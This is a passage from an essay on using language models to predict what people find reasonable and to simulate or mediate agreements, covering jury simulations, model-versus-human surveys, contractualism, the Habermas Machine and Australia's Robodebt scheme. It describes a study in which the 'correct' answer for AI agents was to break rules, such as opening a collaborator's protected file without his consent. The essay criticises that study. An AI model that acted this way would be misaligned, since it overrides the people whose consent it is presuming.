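Arbel wants judges to use these simulations much as they use dictionaries. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), Judge Kimba Wood decided that no reasonable person would have thought a television advertisement was seriously offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Arbel suggests that a judge in her position could first ask a model how the teenagers watching might have understood the advertisement. If the simulated teenagers took the offer seriously, she could still rule for Pepsi, but she would have to explain that she was setting a standard rather than reporting what people think.

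Regulators could also use a language model to test the wording of a label before paying for a survey. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. A tenant in a dispute with her landlord over who should pay for repairs could use a model to get a rough idea of how jurors might react, without paying for a mock trial.

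How useful a prediction is depends on the legal question. Whether an advertisement would mislead ordinary consumers is largely a question about what people think, so Arbel considers simulations most appropriate there. Hand's formula and constitutional limits on police searches may differ from public opinion by design, and a simulation can only measure the difference. Consent, contract interpretation and negligence as courts usually apply it are partly about what people think and partly about what they should do.

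Arbel rules out letting a model decide a case. He thinks models show what tends to matter to people better than they show how much it matters, so a regulator should not use them to measure a small change in opinion. When the stakes are high he wants surveys of real people, and where minorities are affected he wants officials to talk to them directly, because models' answers lean towards majority views. He warns against using models on subjects where attitudes are changing quickly. A court that uses a model should disclose which one it used, the prompt and the simulated people, so that both sides can try alternatives.

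The right to try alternatives is important because apparently minor choices can change the answer. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on the ordinary meaning of legal language, using nine forms of question. The judgements varied between models and with subtle changes in wording. Some models' answers correlated with people's only for some wordings. Opposing litigants could therefore each find a prompt that favours them, and the judge would have to decide which prompt was fair.

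### Twenty-six models and 500 people

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked models for amounts instead of ratings. They used Tobia's 13 original questions, such as how many weeks a building project may reasonably overrun, and added 12 of their own. They asked 26 models from six developers for the reasonable amount only, 20 times per question. They also recruited 500 people online and asked about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount, to see whether the models' answers were skewed towards the ideal.

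The researchers used three tests to compare the models' answers with people's. The Brown–Forsythe test checks whether one group's answers are more spread out than the other's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the groups differ most in the share of answers at or below it. For lawyers' hourly fees, that difference was 75 percentage points. The Brunner–Munzel test estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. The result for the detention of immigrants was 0.94, where 0.5 would mean that neither group tends to give higher answers.

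These tests found significant differences in spread on 20 of 25 questions, in the overall pattern of answers on 23, and in which group tended to answer higher on 19. Many of the differences were moderate, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the models tracked human judgements fairly well. They also write that no average or median was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to accept given the first row below.

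| Question | Median, people | Median, models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

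In all five rows, the models were more favourable to the government or to companies. Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to detect such a bias, so they call this suggestive and plan to test it properly. A simpler explanation for some questions may be that the models repeated a legal rule instead of making a judgement. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice for a landlord to give. Patel and colleagues doubt that answers to their questions were in the training data, but the models could have picked up these two figures from legal texts.

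When asked how much notice landlords should give tenants, the models almost always answered 24 hours. This matches the typical American answer in Tobia's ten-country study, so by that measure the models did very well. But the Brunner–Munzel result for this question was 0.32. If we pick a person and a model at random, the chance that the person wants longer notice than the model is 36 percentage points higher than the chance that the person wants shorter notice. The models' near-uniform answer therefore mostly leaves out people who wanted to give tenants more warning. Patel and colleagues describe this uniformity as treating a legal standard like a rule. The models also mostly agreed on $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, a price on which people varied widely.

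Models sometimes disagreed with one another. For 22 of the questions, Patel and colleagues report the median distance of the answers from the middle answer. Models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of these questions, equally spread out on four, and further apart on five. On detention, the median distance was 60 days for models and eight for people. Disagreement among models is therefore weak evidence about whether people disagree.

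Patel and colleagues also compared the models' 25 answers, taken together, with those of different groups. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men than women, white people than others, people over 44 than younger people, and graduates than people without a bachelor's degree. The largest gap was by education, with similarity scores of 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for non-graduates, where 1 is a perfect match. These gaps are statistically significant, but the researchers calculated them from thousands of simulated combinations of answers from about 250 people, and with enough simulated data even a tiny gap becomes significant. The demographic groups' own answers differed significantly on only three questions. The pattern is consistent across developers and deserves a larger study, but it is weak evidence that models systematically reflect the views of older white men.

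The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers told them to answer without reasoning and gave no details about the situation. A real tribunal would want to know whether the landlord was fixing a burst pipe or repainting a bedroom. Both the models and the people gave quick first impressions, and better information might narrow or widen the gap between their answers.

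### What a perfect predictor would show

Even if future models overcome all these problems and predict people's answers perfectly, a single answer can hide disagreement. Suppose 100 people say how much notice a landlord should give, and 20 say 12 hours, 50 say 24 and 30 say 48. A model that always answers 24 hours matches the median but doesn't show that half the people chose a different notice period.

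Another model could reproduce the range by answering 12, 24 and 48 hours in the right proportions. This would help a legislature that wanted to know how much people disagree. But if a tribunal took one answer from the model in each case, some tenants would get 12 hours' protection and others 48 by chance. Someone with the authority to choose still has to turn the range into a single rule. Rawls's account of the burdens of judgement suggests that people may still disagree like this however carefully they think, so it would be a mistake to treat the range as noise that a better model should remove.

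Neither of these models has grounds for its verdict. A juror who says that a firm was negligent is making a claim about the firm, and new evidence about its brakes could show that she is wrong. But a perfect predictor's output of "negligent" is correct as long as jurors would say the same, even if they are mistaken about the firm.

In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained models on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had classified, and their best model identified illegal stops with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the lawyers, so the score would fall if a lawyer misread a report and the model classified it correctly. The model can still help monitor the police, particularly since it was 95% accurate on the 85% of cases where it was most confident. If its overall accuracy was 90%, it agreed with the lawyers on only about 62% of the remaining cases, so people should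 check those.

A perfect predictor would also copy people's mistakes, including the hindsight bias that affected mock jurors' views of therapists. In Sommers's experiment, the less accurate prediction may be the better judgement. According to Sommers, the traditional legal view is that a lie about something important to the buyer undermines consent. The models' answer, that the customer had not consented, differed from lay opinion but was closer to that view. Arbel speculates that safety training may explain the difference from lay opinion. Deciding whether the models or the people were right requires an argument about what consent is for, which more data about opinion would not provide.

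For some questions, though, what people think is nearly all we need to know. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a panel discussion in which one speaker welcomed models being "prediction engines", because she wanted to find out how people ordinarily understood a law when it was passed. Another thought that models fail as ordinary readers because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. A model that predicted ordinary understanding perfectly would resolve the second speaker's objection, but only for laws whose meaning depends on that understanding.

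Prediction also has an advantage over a fixed formula, because a perfect predictor would respond to new facts. If a tenant explains that she works nights and sleeps during the day, the model would take this into account exactly as people would. However, it would give her objection only as much weight as people would, including people who have never worked nights and don't take the problem seriously. She could complain that most people are being unfair to her, and the model's accuracy would not show that she was wrong.

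### Whether reasonableness needs a disposition

Sibley's A could use a perfect predictor to find the smallest share of the commission that B would accept without making trouble, and then offer B exactly that. The prediction would be correct, but A would be no more reasonable than before, because he would still give B's claim no weight of its own. A system that only predicts judgements may therefore lack something that a reasonable person has.

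*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) examines what an AI system would need to count as a person in Rawls's political theory. Rawls thought a person needs two moral powers. A model that perfectly predicted what people call reasonable might have part of the first, the sense of justice, because it could state a principle and identify which policies people would say violate it. But a sense of justice also requires a desire to act from fair principles, and accurate prediction doesn't give a model that desire.

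Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that a system with no experiences at all could in principle have both moral powers, because a desire may not have to be felt. On some philosophical theories, to desire something is partly to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen. On others, it is only to be disposed to bring it about, which does not obviously require any feelings. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that people could accept whatever their deeper philosophy, so he could not build one of these disputed theories into it.

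Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that current systems have these powers, or that future ones will develop them unless designers deliberately aim for them. The powers would also have to persist, because a person exercises a sense of justice over a whole life, and they are unsure whether something could be a person for only a few minutes. They expect a model would need at least additional software to give it memory and stable commitments.

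Arbel's experiments depend on each session starting with no record of the last, and on the model being able to answer as Mary Alvarez and then as someone with completely different values. This makes the model useful for simulating a panel of jurors. But a reasonable person keeps to fair terms even when this becomes inconvenient, and a model can't keep to terms from earlier sessions if it has no record of them.

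Predicting what people call reasonable differs from having a sense of justice, whether or not machines feel anything. Suppose most people come to believe that landlords may enter a tenant's home whenever they like. A perfect predictor has to change its answer. Someone with a sense of justice would look for a reason for the change that tenants could accept, and would still insist on notice if there was none. A designer could try to build a system that does the same, but it would sometimes predict people's judgments less accurately.

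Whether a predictor's lack of concern for people matters depends on what the system is for. A housing tribunal can consult a predictor, as it might consult a survey, and still act reasonably if its members care about the claims of both sides. But when a system acts by itself for months, in situations its designers didn't foresee, there may be nobody present to supply that concern. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect respect with mutual justification, which means accepting that we owe other people a justification they could see as reasonable. A predictor can help its owner find a justification people are likely to accept, but a swindler could use the same prediction to deceive them.

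### Standards in a model's instructions

Developers who want a model to behave reasonably could give it rules, such as "always give a tenant 24 hours' notice", or a standard, such as "give reasonable notice". *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) supports using the legal standard to assess AI systems. It argues that we should consider what kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many, and whether people could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. A reasonableness standard can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, such as a car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it.

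The answers about landlords suggest a problem with relying on standards. The models almost always gave the same number when Patel and colleagues asked them to judge what was reasonable. If a property company told a model to arrange repairs with reasonable notice, the instruction would look flexible, but the model might apply a 24-hour rule to nearly every flat. The company would not have chosen that rule and might not know about it.

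When a legislature sets a 24-hour limit, tenants know the limit, can ask for the reasons behind it and can campaign to change it. A limit that comes from a model's training has no author who can explain it. A developer or company that relies on a model's judgement should therefore test which rules the model follows in practice and publish them. Someone would then have to defend the 24-hour limit to a tenant who works nights, and could change it if her objection is good.

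## Agreement simulated or mediated by machines

A model can predict perfectly what most people think about notice periods and still leave the tenant who works nights with terms she would never accept. Modelling agreement makes her acceptance part of the procedure. An AI system can simulate the bargain that she and her landlord would reach, or draft terms for them to criticise and vote on. Judging either method requires a definition of acceptable terms, and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a demanding one.

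### Scanlon's test

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The principles are for everyone's general conduct, and the people considering them are informed, free from pressure and looking for an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* contrasts this with Rawls's theory, since Scanlon uses no veil of ignorance and people know who they are. They consider other people's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to them. Gauthier's bargainers justify themselves to others only when they gain from it.

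People may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Suppose a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more. If I am reasonable, I withdraw my objection. One simple way to formalise this is to find the strongest complaint any one person has against each principle, and choose the principle for which that complaint is weakest.

For example, principle P costs one person 8, and principle Q costs each of several other people 5.

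| People who lose 5 under Q | Total loss under P | Total loss under Q | Choice by lowest total | Choice by strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | Q | Q |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | P | Q |
| 1,000 | 8 | 5,000 | P | Q |

The formula favours Q however many people lose 5, because it doesn't add their complaints together. Sometimes this seems right. In Scanlon's example, we must either give an innocent person electric shocks or spoil a televised sporting event for millions of viewers, and most of us would spoil the broadcast. But a loss of 5 is not trivial compared with a loss of 8. Derek Parfit's discussion suggests a case in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day, and the formula spares the one person.

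Contractualists could accept that result. Scanlon also warned that allowing complaints to add up would make the theory much more demanding, presumably because many small benefits to others could then require a huge sacrifice from one person. However, many contractualists want numbers to count at least when complaints are equal. If a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another, all six have an equal complaint about being left to drown. One proposal is to cancel equal complaints against each other. The lone swimmer's complaint cancels one of the five, leaving four, so the lifeguard should save the five.

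Pairing equal complaints does not help with the table, because 8 and 5 are not equal. A designer could treat complaints as equal if they differ by no more than 3, and then choose the principle that gives fewer people a complaint. Suppose P gives one person a complaint of 8, Q gives ten people complaints of 5, and a third principle, R, gives a hundred people complaints of 2. Then P beats Q and Q beats R, because the complaints in each pair count as equal and fewer people have them under the winner. But R beats P, because 8 is clearly worse than 2. Each principle loses to another, so the program cannot choose one unless the designer drops one of these comparisons.

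The result also depends on how we measure a complaint. In another of Parfit's cases, everyone will die at 30 unless we help. We can let one person, Blue, live to 70, or let Blue and a million others live to 35. If a complaint is what someone loses compared with the alternative, Blue's complaint is 35 years and everyone else's is 5, so the formula lets Blue live to 70. Parfit thought this clearly wrong. If we instead measure a complaint by how early the person dies, the formula helps the million, since nobody dies before 35. Parfit proposed that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. Both measures compare one person's complaint with another's, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

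### What makes a rejection reasonable

Critics say that the result of Scanlon's test depends entirely on what "reasonably" means. Anyone can reasonably reject a principle that permits wrong acts, so we seem to need to know which acts are wrong before we can use the test, which would make the test unnecessary. Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" is not an admissible complaint, because wrongness is not something that happens to a person. On their view, we find out what is wrong by comparing what happens to people under each principle.

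People can object to a rule for reasons other than lost welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that survives if nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there could deprive the others of no more enjoyment than a lottery would, but they can object that the rule treats race as a reason for access. A program that measures only enjoyment would rate the rule and the lottery equally. The designer could add a penalty for disrespect, but would have to decide how large to make it.

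The reply deals with the charge of circularity fairly well. A programmer would still need to know how strong each complaint is, and Scanlon's contractualism does not claim that anyone can establish what is reasonable without making moral judgements. Thomas Nagel also worried that, in a world as unequal as ours, the rich might reasonably reject any principle that asks a lot of them, and the destitute any principle that asks less. If so, every principle may be open to reasonable rejection. A program that looks for the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest will still return one, and its output would not show that people had good reason to reject it.

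### Resource-rational contractualism

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Working this out for every decision would take too much time and computation, so the system uses shortcuts in ordinary cases and analyses unusual and important ones more thoroughly. The idea began as a theory of human psychology. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) argued that our familiar moral rules and our habit of adding up benefits are low-effort ways to find agreements that would benefit everyone.

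In the AI proposal, an ideal agreement leaves each person better off than their best alternative, without deception, manipulation or coercion. This is closer to Gauthier than to Scanlon, whose test Levine and colleagues mention only as another possible goal. They suggest measuring mutual benefit with a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies everyone's gains together. If A and B can earn £1,000 only by working together, £500 each gives 500 × 500 = 250,000, while £600 and £400 gives 240,000, so the equal split wins. (This treats money as a measure of welfare.)

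Like Gauthier's formula, this one gives B nothing in Sibley's original story, where A can keep the whole £1,000 anyway. It also cannot be used to choose between P and Q if each makes somebody worse off than before. A programmer must also exclude arrangements in which anyone loses, because the product of two losses is positive.

An AI system would rarely look for the ideal agreement directly. Levine and colleagues describe methods that vary in how the bargaining happens and what it settles.

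| | One case | How much each person's welfare counts | A general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People really bargain | A citizens' assembly debates one decision | Health bodies negotiate how to share scarce resources | A legislature passes a law |
| The system simulates a bargain | It models each person's interests and the negotiation between them | It estimates how much weight people would think a decision gave their welfare | It imagines what would happen if everyone followed the rule |
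| The system reuses an old result | It copies the answer to a similar case | It applies stored weights | It applies a stored rule |

The methods use less computation, and are usually less accurate, from the top left to the bottom right. The system should pick the one with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. Suppose a stored rule would give two people gains of 9 each, and a simulated bargain would give them 10 each but carry a penalty 30 points higher. Multiplying the gains gives 81 and 100, so the simulation adds only 19, which is less than the extra penalty. If the stakes double, the gains are 18 and 20 and the products are 324 and 400, so the simulation adds 76 and is worth running.

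But the same change happens if the stakes stay the same and we measure the gains in units half the size. The units don't normally matter in Nash's formula, but they do once we subtract a term for computing. Someone therefore has to set an exchange rate between computing and people's welfare, and it has to depend on how many people are involved, because a product of three gains grows faster than a product of two. Levine and colleagues present the calculation as one way to formalise the choice and leave the details to future work.

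The proposal's best feature is that it keeps rules connected to the agreements behind them. Levine and colleagues give the example of a road sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A system that took account of why people would agree to the sign could let through an ordinary car carrying medical staff, and turn back an ambulance driver on a social visit. A self-driving car at a red light with an ambulance behind it could estimate what the patient, the pedestrians and the other drivers would agree to, even if no programmer had foreseen the situation. However, drivers would still disagree about crossing the stop line, so the car's decision would depend on how its developer had modelled them.

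### Testing the simulated bargains

Levine and colleagues tested whether written instructions could make four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) trade effort against accuracy. They developed the instructions on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the hard stories, the stranger offers over $1 million for something minor, such as sticking plastic forks in the lawn. In the easy ones, the stranger offers under $20 for severe damage, such as breaking every window in the house.

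The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them hard. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it cannot contact him. The researchers told the models to answer without explanation, to apply familiar rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual and important the case was.

All four approaches did almost perfectly on the easy stories. On the hard ones, the models that followed rules often gave the answer the researchers considered wrong. Simulated negotiation was nearly always right but produced the most text, the measure of computing effort. Models that chose their own method fell in between on both effort and accuracy. The instructions helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

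These results show that models can follow the instructions, but they show very little about whether people would accept the outcomes. Nobody asked any neighbours or collaborators whether they would. The researchers set the correct answers, using mutual benefit as the standard, and in every hard story the correct answer was to break the rule. For the negotiation, they instructed the models to maximise mutual benefit and to treat the result as the moral answer. One of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had also helped to write the stories.

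Under the negotiation instructions, the models also had to assume that their answer would set no precedent. Hank's neighbour might happily accept a few forks in his lawn if he benefits from the deal, but he could still reject a general principle that lets other people's software decide when he would have consented to damage. Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and an AI agent used by millions of people will in practice act on one.

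A simulated agreement is most convincing when nobody can ask the person, as with the surgeon's unconscious patient. If the collaborator will be back in an hour and the file can wait, the agent should ask him. Levine and colleagues include real bargaining among their methods and call it crucial for new situations that involve many people. But when they instructed the models on how to choose a method, they offered only rules or simulation. They also told the models to use a rule whenever a case was standard, even if the stakes were high, though a routine decision can be disastrous for the person it affects.

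### Objections to the bargaining model

In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the psychological theory, some of which also apply to the AI version. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the theory conflates two traditions, one based on mutual advantage and the other on what people can justify to each other. They think strategic self-interest cannot explain moral judgements about unequal relationships without standards of fairness. This seems right, and Gauthier faced the same difficulty. If A could earn £600 alone and B nothing, the Nash product gives A £800 and B £200, as Gauthier's formula did. The ban on coercion does not help B if A's advantage comes only from having richer friends.

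Designers could add fairness to the simulation by changing the starting point or the weights, but then the bargain would no longer explain the fairness. Bocchiola (2015), reviewing a book by the philosopher Nicholas Southwood, describes the same problem for theories that base morality on agreement. Southwood thought that versions based on self-interest are too partial and that Kantian versions build too much into the idea of practical reason.

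Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory cannot easily explain many ordinary judgements about animals and people not yet born, neither of whom can bargain. A designer could give them a representative, but would have to decide what it may demand. According to *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), computing capacity alone does not determine which kind of moral thinking people use. That matters more to the psychology than to AI, since engineers can build a system that chooses its methods by the resources they require even if people don't. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, welcome the commentaries for clarifying the theory's limitations and use them to revise it.

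### The Habermas Machine

An earlier experiment put questions to real people instead of simulating them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that writes statements for a group to endorse. It works like a mediator who meets each party in private before proposing something they might all accept.

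1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system holds a simulated election with these predicted votes.
4. The members rate and rank the statements that did best, and a real vote picks a winner.
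5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.
6. The members choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five people want a compromise, but the model has worded it in three slightly different ways and each version gets one first-choice vote. A rival statement with the other two votes would win under ordinary voting. Predicting individual verdicts is only an intermediate step, because the members can reject statements the model predicted they would like. They also knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

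The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Most were volunteers from an online research platform, and 200 formed a sample chosen to represent the population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) mistakenly describes all 5,734 as representative.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by randomly choosing one member of each of 75 six-person groups to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs,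 and this comparison left out the critique stage, so it does not show how the machine would do against a professional.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put in more work by then. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques, then showed them some machine-written statements generated with the critiques and some generated without them. People ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher.

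### Movement of opinion and minorities

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 percentage points and a four-to-one split scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

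In about 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved towards the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought.

Agreement did not increase among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, which is evidence that the machine did more than expose people to other views. But these people could not reply to one another either, so the experiment did not compare machine mediation with conversation. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

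To study minorities, the researchers turned each text into a list of 768 numbers and used it to estimate where the text fell between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the text towards the minority. People's opinions tended to move the other way, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The weights measure only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could lean towards the minority without including the reason its members cared about most.

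The 200 representative participants took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, with three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Agreement rose there too. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Nothing changed on Brexit. The researchers tested whether bias in the machine's statements had caused the shifts and found no significant link, although a test like this can miss a modest effect.

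Participants heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group believes the same falsehood, the machine's statement may well repeat it. Tessler and colleagues therefore wanted any real use to be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly lists human oversight and a separate way of informing people among the machine's requirements.

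### Proposals and criticisms since 2024

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers uses ranging from informal online discussion to official policymaking. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. Common ground in this sense is a modest aim, suited to a process in which negotiation or a decision comes later. A legislature therefore could not treat an endorsed statement as consent to a law.

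*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation assisted by AI, particularly if they were sceptical of the technology. The study did not test what any AI system would write. But if sceptics don't take part, a statement that every participant endorses could still be unacceptable to many people outside the deliberation, and a designer cannot fix that by improving the text.

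*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms from 2025. Volpe argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the goal, the training data and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argued that faith in technical solutions takes the politics out of public decisions and bypasses the bodies that normally mediate between citizens and the state. The Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* favours using AI to strengthen the human relationships in a debate.

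Volpe's criticism is partly fair. The machine is designed to find statements that people will endorse, and vague statements get endorsed easily. But Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can describe a range of opinions, so a group could endorse a clear account of why its members disagree. Someone has to read the statement to know which kind a group has chosen, because the vote doesn't show this.

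### Replacing the participants or the mediator

Resource-rational contractualism simulates the participants in a negotiation, while the Habermas Machine mediates between real people. The difference matters most when the designer has misunderstood somebody. If a simulated B doesn't mention that he turned down another job, that fact never enters the negotiation. With the Habermas Machine, the real B can mention it in his opinion, or in a critique if he sees that the first statement left it out.

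*Habermolt* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine speeds up mediation, but people still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would let far more people take part in some sense, but the deliberation would again be simulated, and a representative that got its owner's views wrong could agree to something the owner would have refused. Owners could reduce this risk by checking any agreement before it took effect, though this would take some of the time they had hoped to save.

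The two methods also treat a conflict like the one between P and Q differently. Suppose a group of five must choose between a loss of 8 for one member and a loss of 5 for each of the other four. The formula based on Scanlon's test protects the one member. A search for mutual benefit yields no recommendation, because somebody loses either way. Under the Habermas Machine's equal votes, the four win if everyone votes for their own interests. But the one member can first explain what a loss of 8 would mean, and might persuade some of the others.

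### Endorsing a statement and exchanging reasons

The Habermas Machine's participants gave reasons. They usually justified their opinions, and their critiques changed the text. But they addressed the machine, not each other. Under Habermas's rules of discourse, a participant who questions a claim is entitled to an answer. Here, a participant can question a sentence in the draft, but nobody has to reply, and the next draft may leave the sentence out.

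This private procedure has advantages for people who do badly in open debate. A cannot interrupt B or wear him down, and B's vote counts as much as A's. Human mediators also carry messages between people who never meet, and we would still say that those people had exchanged reasons, as long as each received the other's.

Suppose the draft reads, "B should get a larger share because he turned down other work to be available." A objects that he never asked B to do that, and the revised draft includes payment for lost work only if both sides agreed to it beforehand. If A and B both endorse this, each has changed the terms in response to the other's reason. Suppose instead that the draft reads, "Everyone's contribution deserves fair recognition." They can both endorse that too, without learning anything about each other's case or settling their dispute over the £1,000.

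Tessler and colleagues' endorsement ratings would not distinguish between the two outcomes. A better test would be to ask each participant afterwards for the other side's best reason and their own answer to it. If A can explain that B gave up other work, and why he still thinks £400 is enough, the statement has done part of what a conversation would do, though B would still need a way to reply.

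## Automated welfare decisions: the Australian Robodebt scheme

Being able to reply matters a great deal when a government is demanding money. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

### How averaging created debts

Most Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency. The tax office's records at the time usually showed only what an employer had paid someone over a whole year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. If they did not match and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

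Suppose Jess earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. She reports all this correctly. The scheme averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. Under a simplified benefit rule, she can get $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She was entitled to the full $600, but with earnings of $1,000 she would have been entitled to only $150. The scheme therefore claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850.

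Sam also earns $26,000 over the year, but he earns it evenly, at $1,000 a fortnight. He claims benefit for 13 fortnights and declares no earnings.

| | Jess | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Correct benefit | $7,800 | $1,950 |
| True debt | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt according to averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |

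Averaging gives the right answer for Sam. But Jess and Sam have the same annual income and received the same benefit, so any formula that uses only those figures would give the same result for both.

A mismatch in the records is still a good reason to ask questions. Before Robodebt, officials usually asked the recipient or the employer for payslips, although they sometimes used averaging. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt with payslips or bank statements from jobs they had left years before. Early letters left out the phone number of the team running the scheme. If someone did not reply or could not find the records, the scheme kept the averaged figure. It also added a 10% fee to many debts, which would cost Jess another $585.

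### The courts and the Royal Commission

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against the scheme in March 2017. He decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and that the burden of proof was on the government, not the recipient. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his ruling helped the person who had complained but did not stop the scheme. Recipients had no way to get the formula changed, although they could sometimes get a debt cancelled.

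In November 2019, the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato. The Federal Court declared the demand for her money invalid because the information officials had relied on could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed it. That month, the government also stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone.

Other recipients brought a class action, which was settled in 2020. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, covering about 400,000 people in total. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, it put the amount the scheme had collected at about A$751 million. TRT World reports that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion, but that was roughly the amount the government had claimed from recipients.

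A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023. It called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three known suicides and that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Evidence from the inquiry led the claimants to reopen their case. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million if the court approved, which would bring the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law in 2026 to exempt the compensation of about 125,000 people from tax and the income test for benefits.

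### What a better algorithm would have fixed

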